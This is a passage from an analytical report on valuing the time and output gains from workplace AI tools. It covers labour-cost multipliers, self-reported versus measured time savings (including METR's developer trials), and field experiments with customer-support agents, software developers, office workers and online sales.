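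The estimate should leave out overhead by default, and a firm that includes it should be able to name the jobs or floor space it expects to do without. Including it can be reasonable even when nobody leaves. A growing firm that needs a bigger office for each new team will hire only if the team's work also covers the rent, so an hour of that work should be worth more than pay and benefits. If the AI tool lets the firm put off hiring the team, the firm avoids that rent. This reasoning doesn't apply to a firm with empty desks, because one more employee wouldn't raise its rent.

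The choice matters a great deal to the result. For the employee on $80,000 who saves 5%:

| What the estimate counts | Multiplier | Yearly value, as usually calculated | Yearly value, counting paid leave once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary alone | 1.00 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Salary and benefits | 1.43 | $5,700 | $5,200 |
| Salary, benefits and 20% overhead | 1.72 | $6,900 | $6,200 |
| Double the salary | 2.00 | $8,000 | $7,200 |

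The third column applies each multiplier to 5% of the salary. The last column divides the three larger figures by 1.109, because the salary already includes paid leave, which adds 10.9% to wages. The AI tool does the same thing in every row, so a vendor that doubles wages in its estimate can report twice the benefit of one that uses salary alone.

If the firm keeps all its staff and rents the same offices, salary plus benefits, counting leave only once, is the most defensible starting point for valuing the freed time.

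### Whose pay should the estimate use?

Costs differ more between occupations than between burden rates. These are the Bureau of Labor Statistics averages for private industry in March 2026:

| Occupation | Wages per hour | Total cost per hour | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management, business and financial | $59.06 | $87.69 | 1.48 |
| Professional and related | $50.53 | $72.99 | 1.44 |
| Office and administrative support | $25.00 | $36.42 | 1.46 |
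| Sales and related | $26.58 | $35.29 | 1.33 |
| Service | $18.15 | $23.63 | 1.30 |
| All workers | $32.60 | $46.60 | 1.43 |

The estimate should use the pay of the people who have the tool, and preferably of those who use it. Average pay across all staff will probably understate the benefit of an AI assistant bought for engineers and overstate the benefit of one bought for a call center.

The mean is also well above the median because a few high earners pull it up. The average private-industry worker cost $46.60 an hour in March 2026, while a worker at the median wage cost $34.78 and one at the 90th percentile cost $89.70. If everyone saves the same number of hours, the estimate should use the mean, because multiplying it by the total hours saved gives the total cost of those hours. The median describes a typical employee, but multiplying it by the total hours doesn't give that total cost.

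A team's mean hourly cost misstates the value of time savings when those savings vary with pay. Suppose a team has two executives who cost $150 an hour and eight analysts who cost $50. Each executive saves one hour a month and each analyst saves nine. The executives' two hours are worth $300 and the analysts' 72 hours are worth $3,600, for a total of $3,900. Multiplying all 74 hours by the team's mean cost of $70 an hour gives $5,180, which is about a third too high. The correct average weights each person's hourly cost by the hours that person saves, and comes to about $52.70. If each executive saved more time than each analyst, the simple mean would understate the value.

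Pay differences between countries cause the same problem in multinational firms. If half the users cost $55 an hour and the other half, in another country, cost $20, the average is $37.50. At a recapture rate of 50% and a licence price of $30 a month, a user at the average cost must save 1.6 hours a month to cover the licence, but users in the first group need to save 1.1 hours and those in the second need to save three. A firm that looks only at the average might buy licences for a whole office where they cost more than they save. The 1.43 multiplier is also specific to the US. Health insurance makes up about a quarter of American benefit costs, and employers elsewhere may pay for health care through taxes or not at all.

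### Checking Forrester's $38

Forrester valued time saved with Microsoft 365 Copilot at $38 an hour, 19% below the official US average of $46.89. Pay growth since the March 2025 study explains only a little of the gap. The official average rose just 1.6% between December 2025 and June 2026.

The number of hours explains more of the gap. Forrester's $38 spreads its yearly cost of $79,650 over 2,080 paid hours, while the official figure is a cost per hour worked. Dividing $79,650 by 1,860 hours gives $42.82, which is 9% below the official average, and dividing it by 1,800 gives $44.25. The lower rate may not have biased Forrester's estimate of the benefit, because Forrester also credits each user with nine saved hours in all twelve months. If nine hours is the saving in a month without vacation, the model counts too many hours at too low a rate, and the two errors roughly cancel.

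The remaining gap looks larger when the comparison is with office workers, and Forrester's time savings come from departments such as finance, legal, HR and IT. In the US, professional staff cost an average of $73 an hour, and managers and business specialists cost $88. Forrester itself puts the cost of the IT staff who install Copilot at $135,000 a year, or $65 an hour over its 2,080-hour year, but values the time that IT staff save by using Copilot at $38 an hour.

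A global workforce could justify the lower rate. Forrester's hypothetical firm has its headquarters in the US but operates in several regions, and only 30% of the survey respondents were in North America. But the study doesn't give the number of employees in each region, so readers can't tell whether $38 is right for that workforce. For an American firm that buys Copilot for professional staff, $38 is almost certainly too low.

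Correcting the rate raises the ROI only slightly, from 116% to about 122%, because it increases costs as well as benefits. Replacing $38 with $46.89 throughout the model raises the three-year value of time saved from $18.8 million to $23.2 million, but it also adds $1.6 million to the cost of employees' time in training.

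## How many hours do employees say they save, and how well can they tell?

Hours saved are a bigger source of uncertainty than the hourly rate, because few firms measure them. Most published figures, like Forrester's nine hours a month, come from asking people how much time they think AI has saved them.

### Asking about a week that never happened

The broadest evidence comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of a nationally representative sample of US adults aged 18 to 64. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming use it to track generative AI. They ask people who used AI for their job in the previous week to imagine that week without it, and to estimate how many additional hours they would have needed to do the same amount of work. St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) gives the answers for November 2024:

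| Additional hours needed | Share of AI users |
|---|---|
| One or less | 33.0% |
| Two | 26.4% |
| Three | 20.1% |
| Four or more | 20.5% |

The economists divided each user's saved hours by the hours that person worked. The average was 5.4%, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Strictly speaking, this is a productivity gain, because the hours worked already include the help from AI. As a share of the hours the same work would have taken without AI, the time saving is 5.1%.

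The answer brackets add some uncertainty to the average. If everyone in the bottom group saved half an hour and everyone in the top group saved four hours, the average would be 2.1 hours, or 2.9 if the top group saved eight hours each. There is also no bracket for lost time, so someone who spent a morning correcting a chatbot's report can choose nothing lower than "less than one hour".

### Users and everyone else

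The 5.4% covers only people who used AI in the previous week. For the whole workforce, the economists count non-users as saving nothing, which gives a much lower figure. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, put it at 1.6% of all work hours in the first quarter of 2025. Savings in business and financial jobs started slightly lower but grew faster:

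| Quarter | All workers | Business and financial operations |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Q3 2025 | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Q1 2026 | 2.2% | 3.2% |

Across all workers, including those who don't use AI, reported time savings were 2.17% of work hours in the second quarter of 2026. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in that quarter 39.2% of employed adults had used AI for work in the previous week, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024. Dividing the savings by the share of users gives a saving of roughly 5.5% for users, if they work about the same hours as everyone else. That is almost the same as in November 2024, so most of the growth in total savings appears to come from more people using AI rather than from bigger savings per user.

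Firms can easily apply the wrong one of these averages. Suppose a company buys 1,000 licences and 400 employees use the tool in a typical week. If each user saves 5.5% of a 40-hour week, they save 880 hours in total. An analyst who applies 5.5% to all 1,000 licence holders gets 2,200 hours. The number of users is also hard to guess from job titles. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that in most occupations fewer than half of workers use generative AI, even though people in the same occupation do very similar work.

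Other surveys of users give savings of about the same size. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* found a 3.8% fall in working time, and Forrester's nine hours a month is 5.2% of working time. These similar results suggest that people answer the question consistently, but they don't show that the answers are right.

### Why employers and AI companies report larger savings

In the last three months of 2024, the UK government gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. That is about 6% of a 37-hour week, close to the American figure for users. Both figures are based on participants' own estimates.

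The Department for Business and Trade evaluated 1,000 of its own Copilot licences in the same period. Most went to volunteers. Its evaluators surveyed and interviewed users, and watched people do set tasks with and without the tool. Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster, but they analysed data in Excel more slowly and less well. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, though it had collected little data on that question.

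OpenAI's 2025 estimate is higher, at 40 to 60 minutes per employee per day and up to 80 for engineers, data scientists and communications teams, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Saves Workers Up to an Hour a Day, OpenAI Report Finds*. Forty to 60 minutes a day is about 8% to 12.5% of a 40-hour week. OpenAI surveyed 9,000 workers at nearly 100 companies, but The Decoder notes that all the companies were paying customers. The survey therefore probably missed companies that found the tool useless and stopped paying for it or never bought it. If the daily figure covers only the days on which people use AI, someone who uses it three days a week saves two to three hours a week, much closer to the American average.

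In the same survey, people who used AI for about three types of task reported saving almost no time, while those who used it for seven reported saving more than ten hours a week. People whose work suits AI will both find more uses for it and save more time, so OpenAI's customers may not save an employee ten hours a week by encouraging that person to try four more types of task.

Section, a company that trains staff to use AI, surveyed 5,000 knowledge workers in the US, Canada and the UK in late 2025 and did not limit the sample to one vendor's customers. According to EMARKETER's *Most employees using AI are saving less than half a workday*, 68% of those who used AI said they saved four hours a week or less. Four hours a week is 48 minutes a day, about the middle of OpenAI's range.

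#### Estimates from usage data

In 2025, Anthropic took a different approach. It had its model, Claude, read 100,000 of people's conversations with Claude and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI. The average estimate was about 90 minutes, and the estimated time saving was around 80%.

An 80% cut in task time is hard to reconcile with what workers report. Americans spend about 6.3 of every 100 work hours using AI, according to the FRED Blog. If AI cut the time for those tasks by 80%, they would have taken 31.5 hours without it, and workers would be saving about 25 hours in every 100, but they report saving only 2.2. One reason for the gap is that a chat log doesn't show the time someone spends checking or rewriting the answer.

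METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, tried a similar method on its own staff. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts from seven employees who used Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software on instruction. A second AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript. METR divided that estimate by the time the employee spent typing messages, which gave savings factors from 1.5 to 13. A factor of 13 means that the work would have taken 13 times as long without AI.

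The researcher treated these factors as a soft upper limit on the productivity gain, because people choose the tasks that AI does best and spend part of the day on other things. If someone codes with AI for four hours at four times the normal speed and then sits in meetings for four hours, output for the day is (4 × 4 + 4) ÷ 8 = 2.5 times what it would have been. AI also leads people to do work they would otherwise have skipped. One employee judged that about half of the code changes in a sample wouldn't have existed without AI. Epoch AI, a research institute, also treats its estimates from AI-written code as an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

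Counting output instead of time doesn't get around this. Kwa (2026), an analysis by a METR researcher, starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose that researchers used to spend a share *β* of their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that coding and other work combine in a standard way (economists call it a Cobb-Douglas function). Then multiplying code by *M* multiplies research output by

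*M*^*β*.

With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, research output rises to 2.8 times its old level. If AI-written code is 1.83 times as long for the same job, a figure that Kwa calls sketchy, *M* falls to 4.4 and research output rises to only 2.1 times its old level. Anthropic's staff estimated their own output at four times normal in March 2026. They could be right if AI also speeds up their other work, but the amount of code isn't enough to establish that they are. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the analysis.

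### A test of what developers believed

To check how much time employees say they save, researchers have to measure how much time the same people actually save. As of May 2026, METR knew of only one study of AI and productivity, its own, that had both figures.

Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 software developers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Each worked regularly on a large open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had an average of five years' experience on their projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour to do work they already wanted to do.

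The experiment ran from February to June 2025. Developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to either allow AI, in which case developers could use any AI tool or none, or forbid generative AI. Because developers had defined each task before learning its assignment, they couldn't pick easier tasks for AI. Domenic, a participant who wrote about the experience, submitted 19 tasks from a backlog of bug reports, feature requests and missing tests.

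The 16 developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They recorded their screens and reported the time they spent on each task, including changes requested by reviewers.

| | Change in time per task when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
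| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would have taken the developers 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but they believed afterward that it had taken 80. With only 16 developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so even the low end contradicts their belief that AI had saved them time.

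The measured result also depends on times that the developers reported themselves, but they were reporting how long they had actually worked, and the researchers could compare those reports with screen recordings. The developers were also good at judging which tasks would be long, with a correlation between forecast and actual times of 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. They misjudged how much longer or shorter the same task would have been under the other condition, which is what the Real-Time Population Survey asks people to estimate.

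The researchers labelled what developers were doing in 74 usable recordings. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They also spent somewhat more time doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to its code. Some found working with AI easier, which may partly explain why it felt faster.

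The developers in METR (2025) knew their code extremely well and worked on projects with strict standards. The researchers thought that newcomers or people starting a small project could have saved a lot of time. They considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers".

### What the follow-ups show about newer tools

The models in that study are now far out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which METR began in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the newcomers (from a 15% cut to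 a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero.

METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had left out tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably deterred more people.

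Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't change the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment will show a saving of about 14%.

Timekeeping had also become harder because AI agents can now work on their own for long stretches. Some developers did something else while they waited, so they weren't sure how many hours to record for each task.

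In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, asking separately how much faster AI made them work and how much more valuable it made their work (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of the increase in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across three differently worded questions. The gap could arise because people use AI for things like an elaborate data dashboard, which would take days to build by hand but isn't worth days of work. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. The researchers suspected that familiarity with the 2025 study had made them more cautious, and perhaps more accurate. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may lean towards enthusiasts.

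METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem of developers choosing their own tasks. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster, and METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This compares two AI models, so it can't be compared with the 19% slowdown, which was measured against working without AI. It does show how quickly estimates based on older models can become outdated.

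METR also spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of this.

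The newer evidence makes it likely that the tools of 2026 save many developers time, so the 19% slowdown is not a reliable forecast for them. The second experiment didn't settle whether developers have become better at estimating how much time they save.

### Which way the errors push

Most of the errors in self-reported savings push the figure up, but not all of them:

| Source of error | Effect on the estimate |
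|---|---|
| Users forget time spent prompting, waiting and checking | Too high |
| A pilot recruits enthusiasts, and the firm applies their savings to everyone | Too high |
| Users want to keep their licence | Too high |
| The survey has no answer for time lost | Too high |
| Users count work they would never have done by hand | Too high |
| The top answer has no upper limit, and the analyst counts it as the minimum | Too low |
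| Users spend the time on better work instead of finishing sooner | Too low, as a measure of the benefit |
| The firm automates a whole task, so no employee reports saving time on it | Too low |
| Users misremember the week | Either way |
| Users round to a convenient number | Either way |

Time savings are often small enough that rounding can distort them substantially. Someone who saves 20 minutes a day and calls it half an hour overstates the saving by 50%. Errors in recall probably push estimates up on balance, because people are more likely to remember that AI drafted a report in one minute than that they spent 15 minutes correcting it. Asking about last week, as Bick and colleagues do, should give better answers than asking at the end of a three-month pilot.

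If a firm fully automates a task and lays off the people who did it, a survey of workers will miss the gain, according to an interview with Bick in the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025). This matters more for national statistics than for a firm, which knows whom it has laid off.

The recapture rate doesn't correct errors in the reported hours, because it is only multiplied by them. If Forrester's users actually save six hours a month instead of nine, the benefit at the same 50% recapture rate falls from $171 to $114 per user. An analyst who distrusts the reported hours should reduce them separately, before applying the recapture rate. METR's 2025 study gives no general figure for that reduction. Its 16 developers reported a saving when they had lost time, so multiplying their estimate by any positive percentage would still have shown a benefit.

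## What have field experiments found about workers' output?

Employees can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up, as METR's first trial with developers showed. A firm can avoid this problem by measuring output, such as the customer problems its staff solve, the code they finish or the goods they sell. It also needs a comparison group, because output changes for other reasons, such as the season or new staff learning the job. A field experiment creates that group by giving the tool to randomly chosen workers or customers and comparing them with the rest.

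del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, reviewed this research and put the typical productivity gain at 15% to 30% in field experiments. In controlled trials, where people usually do one set task, it was 20% to 60%. Neither range can go straight into an ROI estimate, because the studies count different kinds of output and different groups of people.

### Customer-support agents

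*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known workplace study, used a staggered rollout rather than a full experiment. It followed 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American seller of business software. The firm introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant suggested replies during each chat, which agents could send, edit or ignore.

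Only 1,636 of the agents got the tool, at different times, because the firm had a limited budget and only two people to train them. The researchers compared how much each agent's output changed after they got the tool with the change over the same months among agents without it. Managers chose who went first, so the groups may have differed in ways the data didn't show. A randomised pilot with about 50 agents gave similar results, but the researchers had no data on its control group, so they compared the pilot's users with all the other agents.

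With the tool, agents resolved 0.30 more problems an hour, a rise of 15% from 1.97. Agents with the tool resolved 2.5 problems an hour and agents who never got it resolved 1.7, but this 47% gap overstates the tool's effect. The agents who got the tool were already faster before they had it, and they gained experience while they used it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the average chat became 3.7 minutes (8.5%) shorter. On its own, that would raise output per hour by about 9%. Most of the remaining gain came from agents handling more chats at once, so an analyst who only timed the chats would have missed more than a third of the total gain. On average, the share of problems resolved and customer satisfaction barely changed.

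This result is unusually easy to use in an ROI estimate because answering chats is most of an agent's job. If the number of customer problems stays the same, a firm with 100 agents could manage with about 87. Industry estimates cited in the study suggest that 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year. At that rate, the firm could reach 87 in about three months by not replacing those who leave, which would be a cashable saving.

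The 15% depends heavily on the agents' skill and experience. Output rose by 36% among the least skilled fifth and not at all among the most skilled. Agents with less than a month's experience resolved 0.7 more problems an hour, while those with over a year's experience showed no gain. New agents with the tool performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. A firm with high turnover could therefore expect a large benefit, while one with a stable, experienced team might get almost none.

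#### A randomised test at Alibaba

The effect was much smaller in a randomised experiment on similar work. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 agents with less than a year's experience at Taobao, a shopping site owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. For four weeks in January and February 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 of them an assistant built on its own Qwen language models. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

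Access to the assistant cut the time Taobao's agents took to identify the problem by 7.9%, or about three seconds. It cut the length of the whole chat by 1.1%, or about five seconds out of nearly eight minutes. Over 100,000 chats, that would save roughly 140 hours of chat time. But agents typically have between two and three chats open at once, so the firm would save only about 50 hours of their working time.

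Customers rated the service 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale. They were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba hadn't changed its rules on what agents could offer. The assistant could help agents find the permitted answer sooner, but it couldn't authorize them to go beyond the rules.

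Ratings improved but repeat contacts did not fall, so a firm that measured only one of them would have reached a different conclusion about quality depending on which it chose. Repeat contacts matter more for costs, because each one takes up another agent's time. Higher ratings are worth something to the firm if they mean that more customers stay, but a four-week trial is too short to tell.

### Software developers

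GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant from GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, and a separate product from Microsoft 365 Copilot. In 2022 and 2023, it mainly completed code as the developer typed. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three randomised trials of that version:

| Company | Developers | Trial | Who got access |
|---|---|---|---|
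| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022 to April 2023 | About half |
| Accenture, a consulting firm | 320 | July to December 2023 | 61% |
| An unnamed electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | September to October 2023 | Everyone, in random order |

Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests per week, the main measure of output. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague usually reviews before it becomes part of the product.

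That 26% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%, even though nearly 5,000 developers took part. Output varies greatly from week to week, and developers at Microsoft completed no pull requests in almost two-thirds of the weeks. The version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* accepted by *Management Science* also notes that results differed between the companies. An ROI estimate based on this study should show the return for a 6% gain in output as well as for a 26% gain.

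Copilot had a much larger effect on a set task. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked developers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with Copilot took 55.8% less time, which more than doubles output per hour. Real projects involve old code, unclear requests and waiting for reviews, which probably explains much of the difference.

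The 26% increase covers only one part of a developer's output. Developers also review colleagues' code, plan new systems and fix failures. A firm that multiplies 26% by a developer's whole salary assumes that all this other work rose by 26% too. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure the code's value to customers, though Cui and colleagues argue that it is a reasonable measure of the amount of work because each company's conventions keep the size of a pull request fairly stable.

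A larger, newer study found a bigger effect, but it wasn't an experiment. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) used 43 weeks of data on 16,223 Microsoft engineers and compared each engineer's weeks with one another, adjusting for time spent coding. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in the weeks when they used Copilot most than in weeks when they didn't use it. Each engineer was compared only with themselves, so the difference isn't due to heavy users being better engineers. But the engineers chose when to use Copilot, and they may have used it most in weeks when the work suited both Copilot and quick pull requests. The 40.5% also compares the heaviest use with none, so it would overstate the average gain from a licence even if Copilot caused all of it.

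### Office workers' email, meetings and documents

Most office jobs have no output as easy to count as pull requests, so *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) measured time instead, using activity logs from Microsoft's software. Sixty-six large firms took part in a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product in Forrester's business case, between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half of the 7,137 workers got access, and the firms agreed to keep the groups separate for six months.

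Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot reduced this by 1.3 hours. Among people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, the estimated reduction was 3.6 hours, or 31%. They answered about as many email conversations as before. Time spent in video meetings and writing in Word didn't change, although people used Copilot most often in meetings. Regular users finished documents they wrote with colleagues about three days sooner but didn't complete more documents.

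Dillon and colleagues think that people changed the habits they could change alone, such as how they handled email. Shortening a meeting takes everyone's agreement, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. If this explanation is right, giving Copilot to a whole department could save more time. The researchers found no clear difference in effects for workers with more Copilot users around them, but even in this group, only about 37% of a worker's close colleagues had it.

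The 1.3 hours a week come to 5.6 hours a month for each person with a licence, compared with the nine Forrester assumed. At Forrester's hourly rate of $38 and recapture rate of 50%, 5.6 hours are worth $106 a month instead of $171. That is still well above the $30 price of a licence.

This estimate may be too high. About 0.3 of the 1.3 hours came from email outside regular working hours, and a firm doesn't normally pay salaried staff extra for that time. Without it, the value falls to about $82. The logs may also exaggerate the saving, because they treat email as continuous until there is a 15-minute gap. Someone who switches from checking the inbox every ten minutes to answering everything in one block will seem to spend much less time on email, even if reading and writing take just as long. On the other hand, people may have saved time on spreadsheets or other tasks that the researchers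 didn't measure.

The study doesn't measure productivity directly. A firm can use its figures for hours saved in an ROI estimate, which are better than self-reported ones, but still has to assume the recapture rate and the value of each hour.

### Being offered a tool and using it

The 1.3 and 3.6 hours come from the same experiment. The smaller figure is the average effect of being offered Copilot, including on people who ignored it. The larger one is an estimate for regular users. Comparing regular users directly with everyone else would be misleading, because people who choose to use a tool may already work differently. Researchers use the random offer to get around this. If the offer changes nothing for people it doesn't turn into users, then

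effect on users = effect of the offer ÷ rise in the share of users.

In the Copilot trial, the offer cut time spent on email by an average of 1.29 hours, and the two published estimates imply that it raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points. Dividing 1.29 by 0.36 gives 3.6 hours. The condition probably doesn't hold exactly here, which would make this figure too high. Someone who used Copilot in a third of the weeks doesn't count as a regular user but may still have saved time, and the formula attributes that time to the regular users.

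Ni and colleagues made the same calculation for Alibaba, where agents used the assistant's suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats:

| Outcome | Effect of the offer | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly time on email, Copilot trial | −1.3 hours | −3.6 hours |
| Time to identify the problem, Alibaba | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of chat, Alibaba | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating out of five, Alibaba | +0.04 | +0.18 |

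The 26% increase for software developers is also the effect of using the tool rather than of having access to it. In the Microsoft trial, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and reminders five months later raised this to 42.5%. If 42.5% of developers use a tool and each completes 26% more work, the total output of all developers with access rises by about 11%.

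A firm that buys a licence for every employee should base its estimate on the average effect of offering the tool, because it also pays for people who never open it. A $30 monthly licence saves the average person with access 5.6 hours of email time, at about $5.40 per hour saved, and saves a regular user 15.4 hours, at about $1.90 per hour. Cancelling unused licences moves a firm towards the lower cost and raises its ROI, but doesn't change the total hours saved.

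Take-up also varies widely between firms. In the least active of the 66 firms, workers with access used Copilot in 6.3% of weeks on average, and in the most active they used it in 75%. A worker's firm predicted use better than industry or earlier work habits did. Training and management may explain this, but the researchers had no data on either. An average from other companies is therefore a poor forecast of a firm's own use, which the firm can easily check in its records.

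### Sales at an online retailer

A sale is closer to a firm's payoff than a saved hour, because it is already in dollars and needs no recapture rate. The analyst only has to work out the contribution margin. A randomised control group provides a good estimate of what the firm would have sold anyway, which Sassone argued nobody could know.

Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report seven experiments at a large online retailer that sells across borders. The company ran them between September 2023 and June 2024, changing one process at a time and keeping prices the same. The researchers had detailed sales data for five:

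| Use of AI | What the control group had | Sample | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answering questions before a purchase | A message that no service was available | 44,614 customers | +16.3% |
| Interpreting and translating searches | Basic translation | 1.8 million customers | +2.9% |
| Writing product descriptions | Existing descriptions, if any | 4.8 million customers | +2.1% |
| Writing phone notifications | Standard messages written by staff | 13.7 million customers | +1.6%, not statistically significant |
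| Rewriting titles for Google adverts | Sellers' own titles | 1.2 million products | −4.5%, not statistically significant |

The retailer's own analysts evaluated the other two uses. They reported that AI raised the success rate in disputes over reversed card payments by 15% and that live translation raised customer satisfaction by 5.2%.

Fang and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to what each use of AI replaced. The chatbot did not replace an existing service, so its 16.3% figure is a poor guide for a shop that already has people answering questions. In a further test, customers who got the chatbot, with a human agent available when needed, spent 11.5% more than customers who dealt only with human agents. That result is a better guide for a shop with a support team, although the evidence for it is weaker. The AI-written advert titles may have failed because the model had no special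 training for advertising and left out words that shoppers search for.

The payoff depends on how much of the extra sales is profit. The chatbot added $0.27 in sales for each customer who asked a question. At a 20% contribution margin, that is about 5.5 cents, so the chatbot has to cost less than that per customer to pay for itself. Fang and colleagues estimate that the four uses with positive effects, including the uncertain one for notifications, add about $5 in sales per consumer per year. At the same margin, this would be $1 before the cost of building and running the AI. The margin could be much lower on goods from outside sellers, where a marketplace typically keeps only a commission.

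The annual figure also assumes that effects measured over periods of one day to two months will last all year. They may fade if some customers were responding to the novelty or if competitors copy the improvements. Lower quality doesn't seem to explain the gains, at least in the short run. Product returns didn't increase significantly in any of the four experiments where the researchers could track them, and they fell by 3.9% for the product descriptions and 11.4% for the notifications.

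The notification experiment also shows how hard it is to detect small effects on sales. Even with 13.7 million customers, the result is consistent with anything from a fall in sales of about 5% to a rise of about 8%, because so few people bought anything. Only about 40% of the customers in the AI group received an AI-written message, which made any effect harder to detect. A company with a few thousand customers has little chance of confirming the small sales gains that Forrester's business case assumes.

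### Tasks inside and outside the tool's abilities

To test how much the choice of task matters, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group tasks designed to resemble their normal work. Some of the consultants had access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. According to *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks that suited it, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of over 40% higher quality. AI could make their performance worse on tasks beyond its abilities.

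Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between these kinds of task a "jagged frontier", because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person may fall on different sides of it. A consultant who doesn't know where the boundary lies may trust a fluent but wrong answer. An ROI estimate based only on suitable tasks would leave out the cost of those mistakes, and one bad recommendation to a client could cost more than the firm saves by producing hundreds of slides faster.

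The experiment's participants were realistic, but its setting was not, because the researchers chose the tasks. The 25.1% therefore applies to those tasks and not to a consultant's whole week, which also includes meeting clients, collecting data and travelling. Evidence from law has the same limitation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Choi and Schwarcz in which AI helped law students on a law school exam, but a law firm can't tell from an exam how much time AI would save its lawyers on client work. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that over 70% of experiments used simple, well-defined tasks.

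### Do beginners or experts gain more?

In most of these studies, including those of customer-support agents and software developers, beginners and weaker performers gained the most. Among the consultants, performance improved by about 43% in the lower-performing half and 17% in the upper half. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI passes on what the best workers already know. The company that built the support assistant had given extra weight to top agents' chats when training it, so its suggestions to the best agents were partly based on their own chats.

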